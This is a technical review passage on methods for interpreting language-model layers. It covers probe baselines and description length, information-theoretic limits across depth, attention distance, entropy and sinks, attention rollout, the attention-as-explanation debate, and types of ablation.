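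| Task | Embeddings | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share of gain without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Syntactic relation between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Phrase type | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |

For part of speech and syntactic relations, more than two thirds of the improvement appears even when the layers above the embeddings are untrained. A random recurrent layer still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use them. This is a particular problem for the expected layer, which averages the gains in accuracy without separating those due to training from those due to mixing. The shares in the table apply to ELMo. A transformer with random attention weights would mix words differently, so each model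 needs its own untrained baseline.

Subtracting the untrained network's score can also understate what training taught the model about part of speech. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's layer 2 scores only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network on part of speech, but 10.5 points lower on the control task. The lower control score means that the probe has less access to word identity in layer 2, so it must be getting its part-of-speech answers partly from something else.

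### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how much training data the probe needed. A probe might reach 97 per cent after training on a few hundred words at one layer but need a million at another. Voita and Titov introduced minimum description length probing, which takes this difference into account.

The method treats probing as a problem of sending data. A sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must send them in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

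The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, and the cost has to reflect that. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on these labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the block after that, and continue until all the labels have been sent. The total is

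codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, most blocks are cheap and the total is small. A second version, the variational code, adds the cost of transmitting the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. The two versions gave similar results.

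For part of speech in ELMo, a probe with two intermediate steps of 1,000 units each gave these results with the online code:

| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Codelength, real task (kilobits) | Codelength, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Sending the real labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels need a much longer code because the probe has to memorise them word by word.

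Codelength is also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 per cent at layer 1 and 97.31 per cent at layer 2. With another seed, it was 97.38 and 97.48 per cent, which reversed the ranking. Layer 1 was clearly better by codelength for all five seeds.

Layer 1 scores better on codelength, but layer 2 scores better on selectivity. Codelength is probably the better guide to whether part of speech can be read out from a layer, because it depends on how easily a probe learns part of speech from that layer. Selectivity also rises when a layer loses information about word identity.

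Description length grows with the number of examples and labels, so it can be used to compare layers on one task but not to show directly that part of speech comes before coreference. Its two versions, the variational and online codes, can also disagree. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was clearly longer for the random model (65 against 55). *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a related approach and judges probes on accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either measure alone. Description-length probes are still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

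### Why information cannot grow with depth

Even when probe accuracy rises across layers, the hidden states of a whole sentence cannot contain more information about a property, in the standard mathematical sense, at later layers than at earlier ones.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a label T, such as a word's part of speech, and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state R is known. The information that R contains about T, called the mutual information, is the difference:

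I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, H(T) for part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on the hidden states of multilingual BERT reduces this to 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contain about 3.38 bits of information about the label, or more if a better probe exists.

The argument about depth has four steps:

1. A model with fixed weights always computes the same hidden states from the same sentence, and it computes the states at layer 5 from those at layer 4.
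2. Anyone who has all the hidden states at layer 4 could run layer 5 on them. Any guess about T that is possible from layer 5 is therefore possible from layer 4 as well.
3. Layer 5 cannot contain more information about T than layer 4. The same holds for every pair of adjacent layers, so I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; layer 0) ≥ I(T; layer 1) ≥ … ≥ I(T; last layer).
4. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle work back from the last layer to the sentence. In that case, no information is lost and all these quantities are equal.

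The third step is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Pimentel and colleagues used it to show that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. The true information profile for a whole sentence would then be flat across layers, so any rise in a measured profile must come from how easily the probe can extract the information.

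The hidden state of a single token is different, because attention adds information from other tokens as it passes through the layers. If probe accuracy at one position rises across layers, the rise can therefore reflect both added context and information becoming easier to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues extend their argument to single tokens by assuming that every contextual vector is unique, so that one vector is enough to identify the whole sentence. They acknowledge that this ignores the limited precision of the numbers in the vector. Also, no probe could learn to recover the sentence from a single vector with a realistic amount of data.

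Pimentel et al. (2020) conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. Hewitt and Liang advise the opposite. Using the most accurate probe makes sense for estimating total information, but it defeats the purpose of a layer profile. With a perfect probe, the profile for a whole sentence would never rise from one layer to the next, and it would not show where the model does its processing.

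In practice, even powerful probes fall well short of extracting all the information in a model's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector whatever its context, and kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate. In six of eleven languages, the estimated information about part of speech was no higher for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they must contain at least as much information as fastText's, since one could look up the word's fastText vector. The lower estimates for BERT would then mean that the information was harder to extract from its vectors.

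A measure called usable information makes ease of extraction precise. Pimentel and colleagues mention it only as a possible exception to their statement that nobody had yet defined ease of extraction rigorously, and credit it to a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues. The measure replaces the true uncertainty with the lowest average loss that a chosen family of probes, V, can achieve:

usable information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

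Here H_V(T) is the lowest loss without the hidden state and H_V(T | R) is the lowest loss with it. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Suppose a hidden state contains two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they match. The best linear probe trained by logistic regression gives each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer writes the product of the two numbers into the hidden state, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

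Probe accuracy that rises across layers can be evidence that the model is doing useful work, as long as the claim is limited to what a particular kind of probe can decode. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because the next layer also starts by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, although they can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

### Information that a model does not need

A property can be easy to extract from a model even if learning it did not help with the training task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by training models on a task for which a chosen property was useless.

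The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the original data, where tense varied. They then froze all the models and trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences, and did the same for the number of the subject and of the object.

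The probes scored as follows, in per cent, for a recurrent model that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Always guessing the most common label would score 50.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across the four kinds of model tested, holding a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The probe could not have scored highly by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its training data did not appear in its test data.

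Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a recurrent model on the full data from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.4 per cent. Making tense useless for the task still had little effect. In the smaller datasets, the scores were 63.75 per cent when tense varied and 63.07 per cent when it was constant.

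In one experiment, researchers trained a model to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when the researchers made the model's hidden states smaller, which suggests that a model with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need. Current language models have plenty of spare capacity because their hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

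The experiments show that high probe accuracy for tense is not evidence that a model uses tense, because the accuracy could be just as high if it did not. They don't show that language models ignore tense, since none of the models tested was a transformer and the training task was much narrower than predicting text. A language model has to predict all kinds of words, so it probably has some use for almost every linguistic property. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the property from the hidden states and checks whether the output changes.

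### What determines the order of tasks

The pipeline theory depends on comparisons between tasks, such as the claim that models process part of speech in earlier layers than coreference. These comparisons are less reliable than comparisons between layers on a single task, because the tasks differ in much more than linguistic scale.

A single average can hide how the layer weights behind it are distributed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* found that the weights behind averages like those in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* can have several peaks and valleys. Results also depend on the seed, since a different one was enough to reverse the order of ELMo's two layers. Niu and colleagues found stronger regularities with their probe, GridLoc, so a profile that averages over seeds, training rounds and token positions may hide the more important pattern.

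Differences in example difficulty can by themselves make one task appear to be handled in earlier layers than another. Suppose a probe can solve all easy examples from layer 1 and all hard ones from layer 8, whatever the task. If 90 per cent of part-of-speech examples are easy, the expected layer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. If 40 per cent of coreference examples are easy, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2. Part of speech appears to come much earlier, although equally hard examples become solvable at the same layer in both tasks. Comparing examples of similar difficulty across the tasks would reveal this.

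A single layer number for "syntax" also depends partly on which words are in the test set. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, measured how well BERT could predict masked words at each layer, without training a probe. They reproduced the general localisation from the probing studies, which suggests that it isn't just a product of the probes. But they found syntactic and semantic information at different layers for different categories of word.

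Distance between words is probably the most serious confound for claims about linguistic scale, because larger units tend to connect words further apart. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied this confound with the structural probe in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They calculated the share of links the probe recovered for each of 42 syntactic relations, rather than one score for the whole tree. They tested five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B, a next-token model with 6 billion parameters.

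Recovery fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off, in all five models. For BERT-base, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted the following formula:

share recovered = 1.045 − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance − 0.082 × diversity of heads

The head of a link is the word that the other word depends on. In the agreement example, "are" is the head of "keys". Heads are diverse when they include many words with dissimilar meanings. The formula accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation between relations. If two relations differ only in typical length, with one spanning two words and the other eight, the formula predicts a difference of 0.252 × ln 4, or about 35 percentage points.

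Deeper layers are better than shallower ones at recovering links between distant words. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as support for Someya and colleagues' conclusion that BERT builds phrases before clauses. But it fits at least as well with the rival explanation that BERT simply connects nearby words first. The same problem affects the pipeline's order, since part of speech concerns a single word while coreference often connects words in different sentences.

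Distance does not fully explain the results, because some relations, such as the link between a verb and a clause that serves as its object, clearly depart from the general pattern, and the diversity of heads matters separately. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the model, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Still, their method scores each relation at each distance, so it could be used to compare phrase-level and clause-level links of equal length.

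### What a layer profile should include

A published layer profile needs at least the following information:

- the type and size of the probe, the amount of training data and the method of extracting word vectors
- the score at every layer, including layer 0, alongside any peak or expected layer
- the same profile for an untrained copy of the model
- the score on a control task that targets the most likely shortcut, reported separately as well as in the selectivity
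- the variation between random seeds and between test sentences
- separate scores for short and long distances, and for easy and hard examples
- if a causal test will follow, the data used to choose the layer, which should not overlap with the data for that test

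## Measuring how far and how widely each layer attends

Attention weights give more direct evidence than probes about how information moves between tokens, but there are too many weights to inspect one by one. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 727,200 weights. Researchers summarise the weights of each head or layer in a few statistics and plot these against depth.

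### Distance, entropy and agreement with syntax

In the formulas below, α_ij is the weight that a head gives to token j when it updates token i.

The formula for attention distance, the average number of positions that attention spans, is

distance for token i = Σ_j α_ij × |i − j|

Attention entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention:

entropy for token i = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and log n if the head spreads it evenly over n tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the entropy gives an equivalent number of tokens, so 2.3 nats is as wide as even attention over 10 tokens. Researchers average the entropy over tokens, texts and heads to get a figure for a layer.

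There are two common ways to compare attention with syntax. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated the word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of a syntactic link and counted how often the prediction was right. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, calculated the share of all attention between syntactically linked words.

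Here is an invented set of weights for "cabinet" in a model that predicts the next token:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Distance from "cabinet" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attention distance is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.875. The entropy is 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats, the same as for attention spread evenly over about 3.4 tokens. The largest attention weight goes to the opening "The", which has no direct syntactic link to "cabinet", so Clark and colleagues' method would count it as a mistake. "Cabinet" has direct syntactic links only to "to" and the second "the", so 12.5 per cent of its attention goes to words it is linked to.

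Neither method counts the head's weight on "keys" as a match, because the syntactic path from "cabinet" to "keys" goes through "to". But that weight could help the model predict "are", so a head can be useful for syntax and still agree poorly with the syntactic tree.

### How far even attention reaches

An attention distance of 30 tokens is hard to interpret without knowing the text's length and which tokens the model can attend to. A useful baseline is the distance a head would have if it spread its attention evenly across those tokens.

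In a model that predicts the next token, the distances from token i to the tokens it can see run from 0 to i − 1 and average (i − 1)/2. Averaging this over all T tokens in the text gives

baseline when tokens see only the past = (T − 1)/4

In BERT, the average distance over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, is

baseline when tokens see both sides = (T² − 1)/(3T), or about T/3

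In a text of 101 tokens, attention spread evenly has an average distance of 25 tokens in a next-token model and 33.7 in BERT. A distance of 30 is therefore above the baseline for a next-token model but below it for BERT.

Entropy also has a baseline that depends on position. If token i in a next-token model spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the entropy is log i. In a 512-token text, this baseline rises from 0 nats at the first token to 6.24 at the last, with an average of 5.25. Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum, so that 1 always means even attention.

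### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token that has little to do with the text. Vig and Belinkov found that in GPT-2 small, 57 per cent of attention on average went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads the figure was over 97 per cent. Researchers call a token like this an attention sink.

BERT's main sink is the separator, a marker that the software adds after each stretch of text. Clark and colleagues found that it received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Each input had up to 128 tokens, two of them separators, so attention spread evenly across the tokens would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

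Sinks probably arise because the attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Clark and colleagues found some evidence for this in BERT. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes to the weight on the separator also have little effect on BERT's predictions.

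Sinks can make attention distance almost meaningless. Suppose every token in a 101-token text puts 60 per cent of its attention on the first token. The average distance to the first token is 50, so the sink alone contributes 0.6 × 50 = 30 to the layer's attention distance. The other 40 per cent can only add to this, whereas evenly spread attention would give a distance of 25. If the other 40 per cent all goes to the previous token, the distance is about 30.4, even though the layer uses only the previous token and the sink. This is a serious problem for any theory that sorts layers by a threshold on attention distance.

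The usual correction is to leave the sink out, as Vig and Belinkov did with the first token. In the example, this reduces the distance from 30.4 to about 1. But for a head with 97 per cent of its attention on the sink, the corrected figure describes only the other 3 per cent. It is safer to report the sink's share alongside the corrected distance and to check for sinks elsewhere in the text, since BERT's deep layers also attend heavily to full stops and commas.

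A sink can also affect a measurement at just one distance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention weakens with distance in several models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, the average weight at a distance of 100 tokens was 3.7 times the weight at 5 tokens. They traced this to measurements that landed on the first token, and excluded that distance.

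### Early results on GPT-2 and BERT

Vig and Belinkov measured GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. When they left out the first token, attention reached farthest in the deepest layers and agreed most with syntax in what they called the middle layers. This looks like good support for the theory that the model handles syntax in earlier layers than larger units.

Much of the syntactic result may come from distance, though. Heads with shorter attention distances agreed much better with syntax (correlation −0.73). The chance of a direct syntactic link was 42 per cent for adjacent tokens, 7 per cent at a distance of 5 and 2 per cent at a distance of 10. The head that agreed best with syntax attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text, and its agreement score was 0.42, exactly what attending to the previous token would produce. The layers with the highest agreement also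 had the shortest attention distances, and they were the third to fifth of 12, which is low for "middle" layers.

Clark and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each head in BERT-base with the best simple rule of the form "always choose the word one place to the right". These are the results for the best head on each relation, in per cent:

| Relation | Layer of best head | Head's accuracy | Best fixed-position rule |
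|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to its verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective to its noun | 4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The rule accounts for nearly all of the success on nouns that modify other nouns, but less than half of the success on direct objects. At least some heads therefore follow syntax itself. No single head follows syntax in general, so averaging over a whole layer can hide the heads that follow particular relations.

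The coreference results fit the pipeline theory less well. One head in layer 5 picked a correct earlier mention of the same person or thing 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a rule that matches the main noun and 69 per cent for a more elaborate set of rules. That head is in a lower layer than the best heads for determiners, subjects and objects, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which coreference comes last. This is only weak evidence against the theory, though, because heads in other layers may also resolve coreference.

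Both studies also found very broad attention in the lowest layers. Some heads in BERT's first layer put at most about 10 per cent of their attention on any single word. In GPT-2, the first two layers had longer attention distances than the next three, so attention distance does not increase steadily from layer to layer.

### Entropy profiles in newer models

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) described a "universal three-phase progression" of attention entropy across layers. In July, Dangal and Shakya reported a different shape for each of three models.

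| Study | Model | Entropy from the lowest layer to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B | Falls sharply; rises and falls; rises and falls again |
| Dangal and Shakya | OPT-1.3B | Falls throughout, from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23 |
| Dangal and Shakya | LLaMA-3.2-1B | W-shaped: 0.91 nats at layer 3, 2.25 at layer 8, 1.02 at layer 14 |
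| Dangal and Shakya | GPT-2 | Goes up and down repeatedly, ending at 2.32 nats |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both tested LLaMA-3.2-1B, and a W shape is also a fall, a rise, a fall and another rise. The main difference is the final drop that Chen and colleagues report. Only OPT-1.3B (an older Meta model) and GPT-2 clearly depart from the three-phase pattern, and Chen and colleagues tested neither. Their pattern may well hold for Qwen3 and Llama, but three models from two families are not enough to show that it is universal.

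The two studies also measured different things:

- Chen and colleagues used only the attention of the last token in each input, while Dangal and Shakya averaged over tokens throughout the text. The last token is where the model is about to start its answer, so its attention may be unusual.
- Chen and colleagues used questions and documents from 11 sets of reasoning tasks. Dangal and Shakya used Wikipedia text, cut off at 512 tokens.
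- Chen and colleagues divided the entropy by its maximum, while Dangal and Shakya reported it in nats.

For a single input, every layer processes the same number of tokens and so has the same maximum entropy. Dividing by that maximum therefore cannot explain a difference in shape, but it does change how to read the height of the curve. A normalised entropy of 0.5 is equivalent to attention spread evenly over a number of tokens equal to the square root of the input length. Chen and colleagues' inputs averaged 78 tokens for one task and 3,760 for another, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to about 9 tokens in the first task and 61 in the second.

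A layer's entropy also depends on how a study combines its heads. If one head puts all its attention on "keys" and another puts all of it on "the", each has an entropy of 0. Averaging the two entropies gives 0, but averaging the weights first gives an entropy of 1 bit. Chen and colleagues averaged the entropies. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3 models during training, averaged the weights first.

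Low entropy may also be due to a sink. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, its entropy is 0.79 nats, the same as OPT's at layer 23. Leaving out the first token would raise it to 4.6 nats. A growing sink could therefore produce the same fall in entropy that Dangal and Shakya describe in OPT as "gradual, progressive refinement". Chen and colleagues found that the heads with the lowest entropy in Qwen3-0.6B mostly behaved like sinks.

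Even without sinks, a head can have low entropy and still attend to distant tokens. In Li and colleagues' data, tokens with low normalised entropy sometimes attended slightly further away than others, because their attention was concentrated on a few important positions in a long text. The GPT-2 head with the longest attention distance that Vig and Belinkov measured, 14.2 tokens, had an entropy of only 0.41. High entropy also does not indicate a late stage of processing. The four heads that Chen and colleagues identified as consistently high in entropy, and described as hubs for "global reasoning", are all in the first two of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers.

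### Weights and vector lengths

A head does not add the hidden states of other tokens directly. It first multiplies each one by matrices that it learned in training, then adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token i as

output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

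Here x_j is the hidden state of token j, W_V and W_O are the learned matrices, and b_V is a learned constant. If f(x_j) is a very short vector, token j contributes little even when its weight α_ij is large. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the contribution by the length of the weighted vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. This measure is called norm-weighted attention.

In the row for "cabinet", suppose the vector for the opening "The" has length 0.2 and the others have length 1. "The" then contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, less than the 0.25 from "keys". Recalculating the distance from these contributions reduces it from 2.875 to 2.125, and the strongest link is now to "keys".

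The correction makes a large difference in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be shorter when its weights were larger, with a correlation of −0.69, so it contributed little despite its large weights. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention to the separator has almost no effect. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so vector length doesn't systematically cancel the weights, though it still typically varies by about 22 per cent around a head's average.

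BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights, so measuring weights alone would miss this effect. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06).

Norm-weighted attention is probably the best simple correction for sinks, because it reduces their influence without needing a list of tokens to exclude. But it still measures only how much a head writes to the residual stream. Vectors from different tokens or heads can partly cancel, and a vector's length may not reflect how much it affects later layers.

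### Tokens that earlier layers have mixed

Attention weights show which position a head reads from, but in higher layers the information at that position often came from somewhere else. In "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at "to" may contain information from "The", "keys" and "to" by layer 8. If "cabinet" attends to "to" at that layer, the attention distance is 2, although the information it picks up may have come from "keys", three positions away.

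Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in a layer and then allowing for the residual stream, which carries each token's own hidden state forward. If W is the matrix of average weights and I is the identity matrix, the adjusted attention is

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the bottom layer to the top:

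rollout at layer ℓ = A_ℓ × A_(ℓ−1) × … × A_1

Suppose "to" attends only to "keys" in layer 1, and "cabinet" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "cabinet" attends only to "to". After the adjustment, half of what "to" contains after layer 1 comes from "keys", and half of what "cabinet" contains after layer 2 comes from "to". Rollout therefore assigns "keys" a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in "cabinet", although "cabinet" never attended to "keys" directly.

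Attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could pass from one token to another. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow from "keys" to "cabinet" is 0.5.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer with 6 layers, which they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure the importance of each input word, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the effect on the model's prediction. They then compared these effects with the attention measures. The correlations are averages over 2,000 sentences:

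| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights are a good guide in the first layer, before any mixing, but a poor one in higher layers. Rollout and flow improved on raw weights, but the improvement did not carry over well to a larger model. In a compressed version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, the top-layer correlations with a different measure of importance were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

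Rollout also has a drawback for claims about individual layers. Because it combines the attention of all layers up to a given one, its distances tend to grow with depth even if every layer does the same thing. For example, if each layer attends only to the previous token, the adjusted attention moves information back by half a position per layer on average. Far enough into the text, the rollout distance is 0.5 after layer 1 and 6 after layer 12, which could be mistaken for a shift from local to global processing.

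Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will both favour early tokens in next-token models, because every later token can attend to them. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports poor results for rollout on generative models and finds that flow requires too much computation for large ones. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation for flow by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

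All of these measures leave out the feed-forward network, which can transform or cancel what attention brings in. Rollout assumes that half of each hidden state comes from attention and half from the residual stream. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets its results as how information would propagate under this approximation, not how the hidden states actually develop. No attention statistic can correct for this omission, so measuring what the whole layer does requires an intervention.

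### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the output. They could also often find a very different set of weights that led to the same prediction. For example, if a model judges a film review negative whether it attends to "terrible" or to "the", the weights do not show why it reached that verdict.

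Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the parameters that compute them, so the model might never produce the alternative weights. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones in Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, which suggests that training had put useful information into the learned weights.

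Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention can contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a large weight means a large effect. Claims about layers that are based on attention weights need that stronger assumption. Most of the original experiments also used classifiers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to language models.

Two recent studies tested the assumption more directly in text generation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model told not to use a certain word. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few important heads could have behaved differently.

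Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. This did not improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and in OPT-1.3B small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not cause it. However, their intervention was weak. They report an increase of 16 to 24 per cent, but in OPT-1.3B the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they checked the increase only at a distance of 5 tokens.

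Dangal and Shakya also cite a test in which models had to recall one of several facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT scored 84.0 per cent and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5 per cent. LLaMA's attention weakens more with distance than OPT's, so LLaMA should do worse, as it did. Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what one would expect from attention, but it is consistent with the view they reject. Two models are too few to settle the question.

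### Long distances and discourse

Attention distance is a poor measure of discourse, even after removing sinks. The long distances in the deepest layers are therefore weak support for theories that put discourse there. Vig and Belinkov found the longest distances in GPT-2's deepest layers using single sentences that averaged 27.7 tokens, so their data contained no relations between sentences.

Some of the long-range heads do something much simpler. The head with an average distance of 14.2 tokens connects words in repeated phrases. A head in the last layer connects the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun, such as "Germany" to "prospects" in "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany". This probably helps GPT-2 predict the verb, just as "keys" helps it predict "are". The link spans about ten tokens, but the relation is syntactic. Discourse relations can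 also span short distances. In "The janitor left. He was tired.", the pronoun is only three tokens from "janitor", counting the full stop.

A better approach is to compare texts that differ in a discourse property and see which heads change. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Context Misleads* with short Dutch stories. In one, a woman eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The ending makes no sense, but the earlier mention of an apple can make it seem acceptable. In a second version, she eats a yellow pear but not a green pear, so no apple is mentioned before the ending.

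Takmaz and colleagues compared the attention entropy of each head at the word "again". In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the heads whose entropy differed were in the later half of the layers. The pattern was less clear in other models. In EuroLLM, a multilingual model, entropy differed even in early layers, and the largest differences were in the middle layers.

These differences cannot show that a head detects incoherence. At "again", the models have not yet read the final "apple" that makes the story incoherent. Up to that point, the two versions differ only in whether the story mentions two kinds of fruit or one kind twice, so the heads may be responding to repetition. A fairer comparison would keep the pear and the apple in the story and change only whether the woman "again" eats a pear or an apple at the end. Each fruit would then have appeared once before, and the researchers could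 measure attention at the final noun, where the models have enough information to tell whether "again" makes sense.

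## Replacing or removing a layer's activations

Researchers who intervene on a layer choose which activations to change and what to replace them with, and both choices affect the result.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer. There are three common ways to do it:

- Zero ablation sets the component's activations to zero.
- Mean ablation replaces them with their average over many texts.
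- Resample ablation replaces them with the activations from a run on a different text.

Zero ablation of a whole layer amounts to skipping it. If layer 5 adds nothing to the residual stream, the hidden state after layer 5 is the same as after layer 4. Zeroing the hidden state itself is much more drastic, because it also deletes what all earlier layers added for that token. Researchers use similar names for both operations, so it helps to check which one a study performed.

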